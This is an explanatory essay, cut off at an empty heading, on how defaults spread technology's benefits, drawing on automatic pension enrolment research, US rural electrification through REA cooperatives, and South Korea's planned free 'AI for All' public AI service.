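# Defaults that spread the benefits of AI widely

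## What a default is and how it decides who gains

A default is what happens when the people concerned take no action. It can spread a technology's benefits to most people, or leave them with a few until somebody decides to share them. Suppose a city library installs an artificial intelligence (AI) tutor on all its public computers. Any student who sits down can use it until somebody removes it. If the library instead buys a hundred passwords for the same tutor and has a librarian decide who gets one, a student gets help only after somebody says yes. The software is identical in both cases and the bill may be too, but the default is different.

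Governments and companies faced this choice with electricity, the telephone and the Web before they faced it with AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and similar tools. The supply chain that brings a model to its users has several layers: chips, cloud computers, the model itself, an application, and a device such as a phone. Each layer has its own defaults. For example, a developer decides whether the public may download its model, and a phone maker decides which assistant comes installed.

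Somebody chose the default, even if it later looks natural. The library's managers decided whether the computers would be open or need a password, probably in a meeting with no students present. Only the people who come afterwards don't have to choose, and this leaves a good deal of power with whoever wrote the first rule.

### Two senses of "without anyone having to choose"

In one sense, the phrase means that the recipient doesn't have to act. Under automatic pension enrolment, the standard example, the employer pays part of each worker's wages into a savings plan unless the worker opts out, so workers who do nothing still save.

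In the other sense, the benefit does not depend on the provider staying generous. A power company with a legal duty to serve must connect a remote farm whether or not its current managers care about farms. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model) cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

An arrangement is often a default in one sense but not the other. An employer can enrol every new worker automatically this year and drop the policy next year, so workers don't have to do anything to benefit, but they depend on the employer's continued willingness. Nobody can take back copies of published model weights, but a person still has to find a suitable computer and set the model up, and most people never will. The second sense is also a matter of degree, since a legislature can repeal a duty to serve, so it is useful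 to ask how hard a default would be to undo, and for whom.

### How well defaults hold

Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns the first sense, and much of it comes from the 401(k), a US workplace retirement account that employees pay into from their wages, often with a matching contribution from the employer. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after one company began enrolling people automatically. Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) summarise the result as employees being 50% more likely to take part. A substantial fraction of the new participants also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed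 this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

That stickiness is harmful when the default is poor. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from the same article that, in simulations, automatic enrolment could lower total savings after only a few years, compared with a plan that makes employees decide. People who would have picked a higher rate stay at the low default, so they can end up with less even though the default reaches nearly everybody.

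Defaults have been studied in many settings besides retirement plans. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with a total of 73,675 participants, each comparing an opt-out rule (people get the option unless they refuse it) with an opt-in rule (people get it only if they ask). The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, that amounts to raising the share of people who end up with the option by about 27 percentage points. The effects varied very widely. Forty-six of the 58 results were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

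Researchers dispute whether published studies overstate the effects of nudges, the family of techniques that includes defaults. A 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 publications found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data to account for unpublished studies, and the average fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, their estimate was 0.12 with an interval from 0 to 0.43, a result they call undecided. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean, which leads the model to infer many unseen negative results. It estimates that about 72% of the significant positive findings would hold up in an exact repeat.

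Missing studies seem to be less of a problem for the evidence on defaults than for the evidence on nudges in general. When Jachimowicz and colleagues corrected for them, their estimate rose to 0.80, though they advise caution because the studies differ so much from one another. It seems safe to expect that a default will usually influence what people choose, but not by any particular amount.

A default that changes what people do at first may not leave them better off years later. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined this question at nine US firms that, between 2005 and 2011, introduced automatic enrolment in retirement saving, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after it with 55,937 hired in the year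 before. For each worker, they counted the money that stayed in the retirement system, including employer contributions the worker was entitled to keep but excluding anything the worker cashed out on leaving the job. They then calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same sum.

Across the nine firms, the automatic rules raised saving by 0.6% of income on average. The older method, which extrapolates from the first year on the job and assumes that 85% of workers accept the yearly increases, gives 2.6% for the same firms. For somebody earning $50,000, the two estimates come to $300 and $1,300 a year.

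Much of the gap comes from workers who had no default but raised their own contributions over time and caught up. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a review from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that participation rose in the same way. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment, about 25% had joined after one month, 55% after two and 80% by the twentieth. Employees also accepted the yearly increases less often than earlier work had suggested. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Job changes account for the rest of the gap. Many workers left before the employer's matching money became theirs, and departing workers cashed out 42% of balances.

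Choi and colleagues warn that nine firms is a small sample. Even when they assumed much higher acceptance of the yearly increases, the combined effect of both policies reached only 1.1% of income. Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, interprets the result to mean that the automatic rules still help and do little harm, but help much less than the same researchers once thought. The lasting effect of an AI tool that arrives on everybody's phone probably depends, similarly, on how many people would have found such a tool anyway and on what they lose when they change phones.

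### Gains from use, from building and from ownership

People who promise to "spread the benefits" of AI often do not specify what they mean. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, identifies four ways in which AI companies use the word "democratise": letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits widely, and giving more people a say in how companies and governments run it. The first three correspond to three kinds of gain. Gains from use are what people get by using AI, such as time saved or better advice, beyond what they pay for it. Gains from building come from making products, research or businesses with AI. Gains from ownership are the profits and rises in share value that go to the owners of AI companies and infrastructure.

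A single default can spread some of these widely and concentrate others. Suppose a phone maker in an invented country of one million households installs an AI assistant on every handset. The assistant is free to use and saves each household time worth $50 a year, so the gains from use come to $50 million, spread evenly. Shops pay the assistant's developer $30 per household a year to appear in its suggestions. Running the service costs $10 million a year, which leaves a profit of $20 million. All of it goes to the three founders, who hold all the shares. The phones cannot run rival assistants, so local programmers gain nothing from building one. Every household is still better off, at least if the shops do not raise their prices to cover the fee. Now suppose the law places half of the shares in a fund that pays all households an equal dividend. The assistant works as before, but each household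 also receives $10 a year from the fund.

Seger and colleagues give their fourth meaning, a say in decisions, priority over the others. They don't consider wide access good in itself. For example, an AI tool for discovering drugs would help a fairly small group of researchers, but other people could use it to design toxins, so a public that had a say might well vote to restrict it. This is a difficulty for defaults in the second sense, because a provider that couldn't take back a benefit would also be unable to withdraw access that proved harmful.

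### Predistribution, redistribution and pledges

The usual alternative to spreading gains from the start is to share them out later through taxes and benefits. In a 2011 paper, the political scientist Jacob Hacker popularised the name "predistribution" for spreading gains from the start. In On Point's radio interview *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*, he described it as making sure that the rewards of growth reach people broadly before government collects taxes or pays benefits. Union rights and rules for financial markets are typical examples. Hacker argued in 2011 that these rules shape incomes more than taxes do, and that relying heavily on taxes provokes a political backlash.

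Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, apply the argument to AI and propose spreading skills, computing power and ownership stakes before AI can make a few owners extremely rich. If the wealth is concentrated first, they expect those owners to have enough power to block the taxes that would share it, and everybody else to have too little bargaining power to insist. Their precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning US soldiers access to education, housing and business loans.

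They are just as doubtful of voluntary pledges. The best known is the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. As Seger and colleagues describe it, an AI company would voluntarily sign a binding commitment to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when those profits passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. With world output above $100 trillion, that threshold would be more than $1 trillion. The money would go to a "Distributor" that funds projects for general welfare.

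Once a company has signed, the clause resembles a default in the second sense, because the company must then pay whether or not it feels generous. But no company has to sign, and one that does owes nothing below the threshold. The clause also doesn't specify who decides where the money goes. *AI Benefits Post 5*, from a series on how companies might give away the gains of AI, considers an expert group whose powers could range from complete control to giving advice the company is free to ignore. The same post describes the accountability of philanthropic organisations as traditionally quite weak. Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, would instead write the sharing of windfalls into a company's legal structure from its founding, which brings a pledge much closer to a default.

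Some critics think the concept of predistribution is incoherent. O'Neill (2019), in *Power, Predistribution, and Social Justice*, is sympathetic to the idea but points out that markets and taxes operate continuously and side by side, so there is no moment "before" government steps in. There is also no natural income for taxes to disturb, because tax law helps determine who owns what. Even the simpler distinction between taxing and shaping markets is unclear, since one policy can do both. Most people would call a tax-funded health service redistribution, yet it also strengthens workers against their employers, because workers who lose their jobs keep their health care. O'Neill concludes that the difference between predistribution and redistribution lies in what a policy aims at or brings about. Liu, in *Defining Predistribution*, written for a symposium on the political economy of AI, also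 calls the idea ill-defined.

Others doubt that predistribution works better than redistribution. Dimick, in *Predistribution and the Law and Economics of Income Inequality*, reports that mainstream economists have long preferred to redistribute through the tax system alone because they consider other tools less efficient. Roosevelt Institute's *The Predistribution Solution* relies on a 2022 comparison of the United States with 26 European countries, which found that predistribution explains why inequality grew so much more in the United States. People's Policy Project's *Do Predistribution People Know How to Read* (2025) replies that the comparison left out children and counted most of the welfare state as income before tax. If that is right, much of the finding comes from accounting choices. Roosevelt Institute acknowledges that the line between predistribution and redistribution blurs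 in practice, and wants both kinds of policy.

Most of these objections do not affect the idea of a default, because it does not depend on where the market ends and the state begins. A child benefit that the tax office pays to every family without an application is redistribution, and it is also a default. A training grant that people must apply for is predistribution but not a default, and it does not help anyone who never hears of it. Huang and Manning's worry about timing applies to both kinds of policy. People who already receive a payment will notice if it stops, whereas supporters of a future tax still have to win the argument for it.

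### Four questions about any default

The first question about any arrangement is whom it reaches if nobody acts. In the invented country, it reaches every household with a phone and leaves out anyone without one. The second question is who can withdraw the benefit. There, the developer could start charging tomorrow, and the phone maker could drop the assistant from its next model. The third is who pays the yearly running cost, because a default lasts only as long as that money does. The shops pay for the assistant, so its funding is safe while they find the fee worthwhile.

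The last question is who captures the gain at the next layer. To capture a gain is to keep, as profit or control, something that could have gone to users or other firms. This question is the easiest to miss, because a benefit can be free to everyone at one layer while firms at the next layer collect the money. If the phone maker noticed the developer's $20 million, it could demand most of that sum for the place on its handsets. Most of the profit would then go to the phone maker, and households would see no difference on their screens.

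## Rural electrification in the United States

The default for electricity on American farms reversed within about twenty years. In the early 1930s, a farm had no mains power unless its owner could pay for a line. By the 1950s, nearly every farm whose owner wanted a power line had one.

In 1930, 85% of non-farm homes had electricity, compared with less than 10% of farms (Lewis and Severnini, 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*). By 1935 the farm share was still only 10.9%, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, a history by the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that financed many of the later lines. The small number of customers along each mile of line was a greater obstacle than distance. A trade magazine estimated in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. Engineers could send power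 100 miles by 1915, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station.

### The line-extension rule

A line-extension rule sets the terms on which a utility will build a line to customers beyond its existing network. Under one version, the customers pay for the line. In *Electrifying the Countryside*, Cooke (1935) complained that companies expected farmers to advance most or all of the construction cost and then pay for their electricity. The usual price was $2,000 to $3,000 a mile. Some farmers built more cheaply on their own. *Rural Electrification Before REA*, by the trade association of rural electric cooperatives (NRECA), describes ten Nebraska farms that split the $6,000 cost of a six-mile line and paid for all later repairs.

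Under the other version, the utility pays for the line, but the customers guarantee it a minimum revenue whether or not they use any power. The utility divides the line's annual cost among the customers who sign up. This method remained in use after the 1930s. An Ohio rule in the Register of Ohio (2009) divides the monthly guarantee among the customers on a line in proportion to their minimum bills.

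In *The Problem of Farm Electrification*, the Oklahoma engineer Kurtz calculated the yearly cost of a rural power line in the 1920s. It came to 17.5% of the cost of the line: 8% for investors' returns, 1.5% for taxes, 4% for depreciation and 4% for upkeep. At $1,200 a mile and three farms to the mile, each farm's share of the line was $400, about five times the investment per city customer. Each farmer therefore owed $70 a year, or $5.83 a month, before paying for any electricity.

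On a sparser road, six miles long with twelve farms, the line costs $7,200, so the utility needs $1,260 a year. If all twelve farmers sign, each owes $8.75 a month. If four of them cannot afford that, the other eight must cover the same $1,260, which comes to $13.13 a month each. A few more drop out at that price, and the bill rises again for those who remain. The road never gets a line, even though the utility has not turned anybody away.

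Lines built on these terms also made the farms they missed harder to reach. Cooke observed that the more prosperous farms in an area eventually got service, which left the poorer ones more isolated and less able to pay for an extension. This produced "finger-like lines" with large unserved pockets between them.

### Cheap loans, cooperatives and area coverage

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, with Cooke as its first head, and Congress established it in law a year later. The REA mostly lent money to other organisations, which did the building. Its loans ran for 25 years at about 3% interest, close to the government's own borrowing rate. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes a typical loan as $230,000 for 250 miles of line and about 800 customers. The agency's engineers also cut the cost of a mile of line from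 about $2,000 to $850, partly by using stronger wire that needed fewer poles.

These terms would have lowered the monthly charge for the twelve farms. At the typical loan's $920 a mile, their line would have cost $5,520, or $460 per farm. Repaying $460 at 3% over 25 years takes $2.18 a month, compared with $6.00 for the investors' return and depreciation in Kurtz's figures. If taxes and upkeep stayed at the same percentage of the line's cost, the total fixed charge would have fallen from $8.75 a month to about $4.29.

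About 90% of the money went to cooperatives, which are non-profit utilities owned by their customers. A farmer joined for $5 and risked nothing more. But somebody had to organise the cooperative, usually a few local people working without pay. They had to sign up members, get permission from each landowner whose property the line would cross, and find a wholesale power supplier. Many states had no law that let electric cooperatives form, so the REA drafted one, and 23 states had adopted it by 1940.

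Area coverage, the principle that a cooperative should serve its whole territory, took hold gradually. In the 1930s it was only a goal, because the loans had to be repaid and the REA generally wanted about three members per mile. One Georgia farmer who offered his $5 learned that his house was too far from the line and that an extension would cost $165, so he spent $50 to move the house instead.

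The road in the example has two farms to the mile, so it would have failed that test too. But suppose the cooperative plans it together with a neighbouring six-mile road that has 24 farms. The two roads then average three farms to the mile, and if every farm pays the same, the loan costs each one $1.45 a month. If the roads were financed separately, each farm would pay $1.09 on the busier road and $2.18 on the sparser one. Under area coverage, 24 households therefore pay 36 cents a month more so that another twelve can have electricity at all.

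Congress made such pooling easier in 1944, when it cut the interest rate to 2%, allowed 35 years for repayment and made the loan programme permanent. More than 78% of farms had power by June 1949, and over 90% by 1953, according to NRECA. The current federal rule, *Area coverage* (1992) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires borrowers to make a "diligent effort" to serve everyone in their territory who wants service and meets reasonable conditions. Where economically feasible, they must do so without charging permanent customers for the line.

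The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations defines area coverage as service to the "widest practical number of rural users" during the life of a cooperative's loan. This is less than an absolute duty to serve, since the requirement comes with the loan and the cooperative may still charge for a very expensive extension. Even so, a farmer at the end of a long road no longer has to persuade the neighbours to sign up first.

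### The utilities' response and the public yardstick

NRECA's *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification* recounts that Cooke had expected private companies to do 90% of the work. In 1935 a committee of utilities offered to take the agency's entire $100 million. It told Cooke that very few farms needing electricity for major operations still lacked it, and that farmers' real difficulty was paying for wiring and appliances. NRECA's *The IOUs Showed Their Cards Early* reports that the companies planned to spend $1,356 a mile. Cooke rejected the plan. Individual companies submitted few applications, and the rates they proposed were too high for Cooke to seriously consider.

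Some companies then tried to stop the cooperatives. They sent people to farm meetings to ask loaded questions about what members would owe if a cooperative failed. They also built what farmers called "spite lines", often almost overnight, through the best part of a new cooperative's planned territory. In the example, a spite line along the road with 24 farms would bring those households power, perhaps sooner than the cooperative could, but would leave the cooperative with twelve farms on six miles, too few for a loan. The competition was also useful, because the cooperatives' example spurred private companies to build more rural lines.

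The companies also had leverage over the cooperatives because the cooperatives bought most of their electricity wholesale from existing suppliers. Wholesale power made up about 75% of a typical borrower's payments, so a supplier could capture much of the gain from a cheap loan by raising its price. The REA refused to finance projects whose wholesale rate was too high. If a cooperative couldn't get a rate of about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the agency would lend it money to build a generating plant. The REA reported that just suggesting such a loan was sometimes enough to bring the commercial price down.

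Supporters of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) made a similar argument about retail prices. According to *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* in Technology's Stories, Congress chartered this federally owned corporation in 1933 to generate power, control floods and develop the economy in seven southeastern states. Roosevelt wanted its prices to serve as a "yardstick". If a public supplier sells power at a published price, customers and regulators can ask why a private company charges more. A public supplier can therefore help people it doesn't serve, an argument that could also apply to public AI services such as South Korea's.

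Private utilities replied that the comparison was unfair because the TVA could borrow cheaply, did not pay the same taxes, and could charge part of the cost of its dams to flood control. The objection is serious because a low public price may mean only that taxpayers are covering some of the cost. Construction costs allow a fairer comparison. Before joining the REA, Cooke and a small staff had added up the cost of labour and materials for a rural line and concluded that it could be built for $300 to $1,500 a mile less than companies claimed. By 1939 the agency's borrowers were building lines for an average of under $825 a mile.

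### What electricity was worth, and to whom

Kitchens and Fishback estimated the effect of the REA's loans in 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, using changes between roughly 1930 and 1940. They controlled for other New Deal spending and for the distance to power stations and transmission lines, since the agency favoured projects close to the existing grid. They also checked for a relationship between the later loans and economic changes in the 1920s, before the agency existed, and found none.

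The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, left total farm output about 3% higher than it would otherwise have been, and output per farm about 5% higher. It also raised the value of farmland and buildings by about 5% per acre. Because this was the Depression, these gains mostly meant smaller losses. The loans also accounted for about 13% of the fall in infant mortality in the counties that received them. They generally had little effect on shops and factories.

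Lewis and Severnini studied the effects of electricity regardless of who built the lines. They followed 2,162 rural counties as large power plants opened nearby between 1930 and 1960. Rural customers used less than 10% of a typical plant's output, so companies are unlikely to have chosen the sites to serve farms. Farmland values, house prices and rents rose in counties that gained a closer plant, but local incomes did not change significantly. Lewis and Severnini calculate that a typical farm household would have given up 24% of its yearly income for electricity, or about $2,400 in 1990 dollars. They attribute 60% of the benefit to better homes and the rest to more productive farming.

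The $2,400 figure comes from dividing a 0.45% rise in land values by a rise of 0.34 percentage points in the share of farms with electricity, so a small error in either number would change it a great deal. But even if the true benefit were only a fifth as large, three farms on a mile of line would together gain $1,440 a year. A mile of line under the REA cost less than $7,200 in the same dollars, so those gains would cover construction within five years, leaving aside the cost of upkeep and power.

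Landowners captured part of this gain without doing anything. Both studies use a model in which people can move between counties but land cannot. When electricity makes a county a better place to live and farm, people compete for its land and the price rises. Farmers who owned their land got electric light and a more valuable farm, while tenants got the light but could face a higher rent when their lease came up for renewal. Neither study tracks individual owners and tenants, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit tenants kept.

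### Subsidies, private grids and the cost of wiring

The loans were a subsidy, even though borrowers repaid nearly all of them. At the 5% rate on farm mortgages, the monthly payment on the typical loan would have been $1,345 instead of $1,091. Kitchens and Fishback value the difference at $43,389, or 19% of the loan. They still consider the programme cheap for taxpayers because so few borrowers defaulted. At the end of 1942, only 0.7% were behind on repaying principal. The low default rate is evidence against the fear of large losses, but the government still took a risk for which a private lender would have charged more.

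The subsidy was also hard to end. When the government announced in 1972 that it would replace its 2% loans with loans at 5%, the agency received more than 3,000 letters, most of them hostile. In a law article, Keck cites later defaults by two cooperatives on loans totalling billions of dollars, and argues for phasing out the programme because little justification for it remains. This criticism seems stronger against the later programme than against the original one, which lent to places where most farms had no power.

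Another objection is that private grids were already spreading. *Powering American Farms* (Hirsh, 2022) traces the utilities' earlier rural work, including the state committees that studied farm uses of electricity. The share of farms with power rose from 3.2% in 1925 to about 10% in 1930, so private companies would surely have reached some of the farms that cooperatives later connected. But growth almost stopped in the Depression, and the companies had started with the easiest customers. An REA economist quoted by NRECA described these customers as mostly farmers on main highways near cities, or in areas where farming already needed a lot of power.

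Waiting for the private grid would probably have done lasting harm. Lewis and Severnini compared counties that gained most of their access to electricity by 1940 with similar counties that gained it between 1940 and 1960. In 2000, four decades after nearly every farm had power, the early counties still had 15% more people.

The utilities were right that a power line alone was not enough. Wiring a farm cost about $70 on average, and the family still had to buy appliances. The REA arranged group wiring that cut the price to about $55 and offered five-year loans to cover it, while other federal programmes helped families borrow for appliances. Within a year of one project's start, 84% of members had bought irons and radios, but only 20% had a refrigerator.

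Outside the United States, many households have stayed unconnected after power lines reached their communities. Masselus et al. (2024) surveyed 41 communities in rural Rwanda that had joined the grid up to ten years earlier. Almost half of the households had no connection, and electricity use was low and had not grown. Lewis and Severnini suggest that scarce credit may be one reason rural electrification has brought smaller benefits in poorer countries than in the United States.

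## South Korea's free AI service and other public options

A public option is a service that a government provides or pays for, open to everyone, alongside private ones. South Korea plans to open one for AI, called "AI for All", on 15 December 2026. It would give 51 million residents free, unlimited use of a Korean chatbot and an agent for dealing with public offices. An agent is an AI program that can carry out tasks, such as filing an application, as well as answer questions. No other country has attempted anything close, according to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026).

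About 23 million Koreans used AI in 2025, and 21 million of them used the free versions of foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *An "AI Ladder" for the Whole Nation*. Those versions have daily limits, and the science ministry fears a widening gap between the people who rely on them and the people who pay. The ministry also worries about dependence on foreign companies, which can raise their fees or end their services at any time, as Koh (2026) notes in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*.

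### What the companies must give away

The state pays for much of the service, but three consortia will run it. The phone companies SK Telecom and KT lead one each, and Kakao, which owns the messenger KakaoTalk, leads the third. *"AI for All" Beta in September, Service in December* (Ahn, 2026) reports the terms officials set out in July. Each consortium must offer a general chatbot for everyday questions, searches and drafting, as well as a public-service agent. The agent should alert users to services they need, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf. The essential functions of both must be free and uncapped. Beyond these, a consortium may charge for advanced or specialised features, or carry advertising.

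This promise has some force. *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026) reports that companies must keep the essential functions free even after they have used up the computing that the state provides. This resembles an electricity company's duty to serve. A ministry official told the July briefing that free access would remain the principle as the services grew more sophisticated. The promise's weakness is that someone still has to decide which new features are essential. For example, the free agent might fill in a housing-benefit form in 2027, while a paid one also calls the office about a late decision. By 2029 most people may expect any ordinary agent to make that call. The free agent would then fall below the ordinary standard, even though it had lost no features.

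Two ministries and 27 public bodies also plan 46 public AI services, 31 this year and 15 next year, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *President Lee Opposes Free "AI for All"*. They include tax advice, electronic certificates and the detection of children in crisis. People should be able to reach them through apps and messengers they already use.

### Three ways in

Six consortia applied, but Naver Cloud, part of the company behind the country's best-known search engine, did not, according to Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*. The judges allotted 50 of 100 points to accessibility and the plan to win users, 30 to quality, stability and security, and 20 to the contribution to the Korean AI industry. The winners were companies with large audiences, which is not surprising given these criteria.

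Kakao will put its service inside KakaoTalk, so users won't need a new app, as Nam (2026) explains in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. KT is building an app called Ieum and will add the same functions to its television service and the web portal Daum. SK Telecom will let people use its agent by phone call or text message, and is preparing it to issue 83 kinds of official certificate.

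No one will get the service automatically on 15 December. People will have to hear about it, pick one of three versions and probably register. Officials said in September that each version was likely to need its own sign-up, though they were considering a shared brand and a common entry point (*Will "AI for All" Become One Service?* (2026), also by Ahn). This is a much weaker default than automatic pension enrolment. It is more like the library with open computers, except that many Koreans can use the service on their phones.

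Phone and text access matters most for people who find apps difficult. A 78-year-old who has never installed an app can still make a call. But she has to know the number and think of using AI when a letter from the tax office confuses her, and a phone line does not help with either. The plan to have agents alert people to services could help her more. Once she has registered, perhaps with a grandchild's help, an agent could text her about a heating subsidy she did not know about. An even stronger default would be for the government to pay people automatically, without an agent, when it already knows they qualify.

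Each consortium aims to have 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. Even if no one used more than one service, that would be 15 million people, or 29% of residents. SK Telecom and Kakao each hope for about 10 million in 2027, and KT is preparing its system for as many as 20 million. Haggard observes that a government can provide access to AI simply by deciding to, but that whether people benefit depends on how AI affects their work and the decisions others make about them.

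### Whose models give the answers

At least half of the AI in each service must come from Korean models that meet the government's test of independent development, and at least 30% must come from Korean models that other companies built. Officials were considering measuring these shares by output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and the units by which their use is billed.

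Reports differ on whether the minimum shares in the two rules overlap. An official told Ahn that a company without its own model could use another Korean firm's model for half of its output and would automatically meet the 30% rule. The shares would then overlap, and foreign models could generate up to 50 of every 100 tokens. But *Domestic Models the Rule for "AI for All"* (Park, 2026) and *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) give the minimum for Korean models as 80%, which leaves at most 20 of every 100 tokens for foreign ones. Either way, officials want foreign models used only for functions that Korean ones cannot yet perform well, such as very difficult reasoning.

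The 30% rule spreads some of the gains from building AI among more companies. SK Telecom cannot send every question to its own model, A.X K2, so it cannot keep all the experience and revenue. KT's consortium includes two smaller model developers, Upstage and Motif, and the Korean chip designer Rebellions. Users may be worse off, because a company that must meet a quota will sometimes pass a question to a model other than the best one available.

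It is hard to say how large that drawback is. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, puts the technology at almost 90% of the quality of some foreign paid services. The figure is difficult to interpret because a slightly worse answer does little harm when someone wants a restaurant suggestion but could cost a family a lot of money when the question is about inheritance tax. In August the head of 42Maru, a Korean AI company, said domestic models were not yet ready to compete with foreign ones. A Kakao vice-president conceded in September that beating the American companies on performance alone would be difficult for now, and said Kakao would concentrate on convenience.

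Outsiders have had little chance to test the service. The trial that began on 16 October was at first open only to groups such as staff of the participating companies and public bodies (Yoo (2026), *SKT, KT and Kakao Begin "AI for All" Beta*). Officials say they care more about the quality users perceive than about benchmark scores, and they expect to judge that quality by user numbers. But a button inside KakaoTalk will attract users even if its answers are mediocre. The service will also keep changing, since Bae expects it to reach its finished form only at the end of 2027 (Song (2026), *"AI for All" to Launch on the 15th*).

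### How far "unlimited" can stretch

For the launch, the government is lending the consortia up to 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs, the type of chip used to train and run most AI models. Under the July plan for three winners, the top-ranked consortium would get 256 and the others 128 each, although officials could adjust the numbers.

The 2027 budget is 250 billion won. About 170 billion would cover the rent of roughly 2,000 B200 GPUs, 30 billion would go directly to the consortia (10 billion each) for running their systems and working with partners, and 50 billion would help expand the range of agents. The budget is about 4,900 won per resident, or roughly $3 to $4, including 3,300 won for GPU rental. There would be one GPU for every 25,500 residents.

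Whether that is enough depends on what people ask for. Suppose, for illustration, that one GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, or 432 million a day. If all 51 million residents used the service, each could have about 17,000 tokens a day, or 34 answers of 500 tokens. If only the 15 million people in the companies' targets used it, each could have about 115 answers. Most people ask a chatbot far fewer questions than that, so uncapped chat looks feasible, at least if they don't all ask at the same time.

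An agent that compares clinics, reads their web pages, fills in a form and corrects its own mistakes might use 100,000 tokens on one errand. With 7,500 users per GPU, each user could run such an errand only about once every two days. With the 512 chips available at launch, the same 15 million users would have to wait about a week between errands. Faster chips or more efficient models would allow each person more use, while longer reasoning would allow less.

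The service is "unlimited" in that it is free and has no usage cap, but the number of chips still limits it. A consortium short of capacity could let answers slow down, put users in a queue or send easy questions to a smaller model without imposing a cap. The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?* (2026) reports that experts and social media users are already debating whether unlimited access can last.

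Officials expect to distribute the 2027 GPU money largely according to actual use, once they can compare the consortia around March. If SK Telecom accounted for half of the use, it might get about 1,000 of the 2,000 chips. This gives companies a reason to make something people want, and officials have also discussed replacing an operator that attracts very few users. But use is an imperfect measure of benefit. A chatbot that needs six messages to find the right tax form gets more use than one that needs two, so the funding formula will need a better measure than tokens or clicks.

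Paying for the service in later years is a harder problem. Electricity cooperatives could repay a loan for a power line over decades, but somebody must keep renting or replacing AI chips. Kim Se-hyun (2026) reports in *"AI for All" Gets Under Way* that the government has announced five years of infrastructure support. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wants the state to help the market overcome barriers it cannot overcome alone and "then step back". The companies would then have to fund the free core service with advertising and paid extras. Kim Dong-won points out that neither Korean nor foreign companies have yet settled on a way to make AI services profitable.

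The consortia will quickly pass on much of the public money, since chip rental takes 68% of the 2027 budget. That calculation is based on chips from Nvidia, an American company, so the service may reduce Korea's dependence on foreign chatbots while leaving it just as dependent on foreign chips. The consortia gain customers and data. They will store the data, be responsible for any leaks and use the data to improve their services, either with users' consent or after removing identifying details.

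### The president's doubts about "free"

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae-myung questioned the plan's best-known feature, its free service. At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, Bae named free use of a near-premium service as the plan's first advantage. Lee replied that free provision was "not very desirable", because people place little value on free things. *Lee "Opposes Free"* (Choi, 2026) reports that Lee asked for a way to charge without burdening anyone, even if users got their money back. One possibility is a refund in local currency, which people can spend only in their own area. The next day Bae again promised a free service, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

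Lee also suggested giving people vouchers and letting the companies compete for them. He argued that a company that receives a fixed sum to run a service has no reason to work hard. Edaily's *"AI for All" Launches on the 15th* (2026) reports that the government is now considering such vouchers, along with what Lee calls a "data dividend".

These ideas would produce different defaults. If the government automatically credited a voucher to everyone's account, people would only have to choose a service. If they had to pay first and claim a refund, some would forget to claim it and others could not afford to pay upfront. If the 2027 GPU money were divided equally, each resident would get a voucher worth about 3,300 won for the year, so the state would have to spend more or accept that the voucher covers only part of the cost.

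The data dividend would reward people for using the service and sharing records of how they use it. Lee reasons that heavy use improves the models, so the people who supply the data should get something back. He also thinks Koreans who are used to foreign AI need a reason to switch. Bae suggested turning shared data into loyalty points, and Lee proposed points for people who study with the service.

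The principle is fair because it would share some of the gains with the people whose data contributes to them. But it would give the most to those who already benefit most. An office worker who uses the agent all day would collect points, while the 78-year-old who rings twice a year would get almost nothing. It could also be expensive. If points depended on activity, people might leave agents running on useless tasks, and the state would pay for both the points and the chips. Poorer users would have more reason to sell access to their records, which could be very personal in a service that handles tax and health questions.

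### Public models and bought subscriptions

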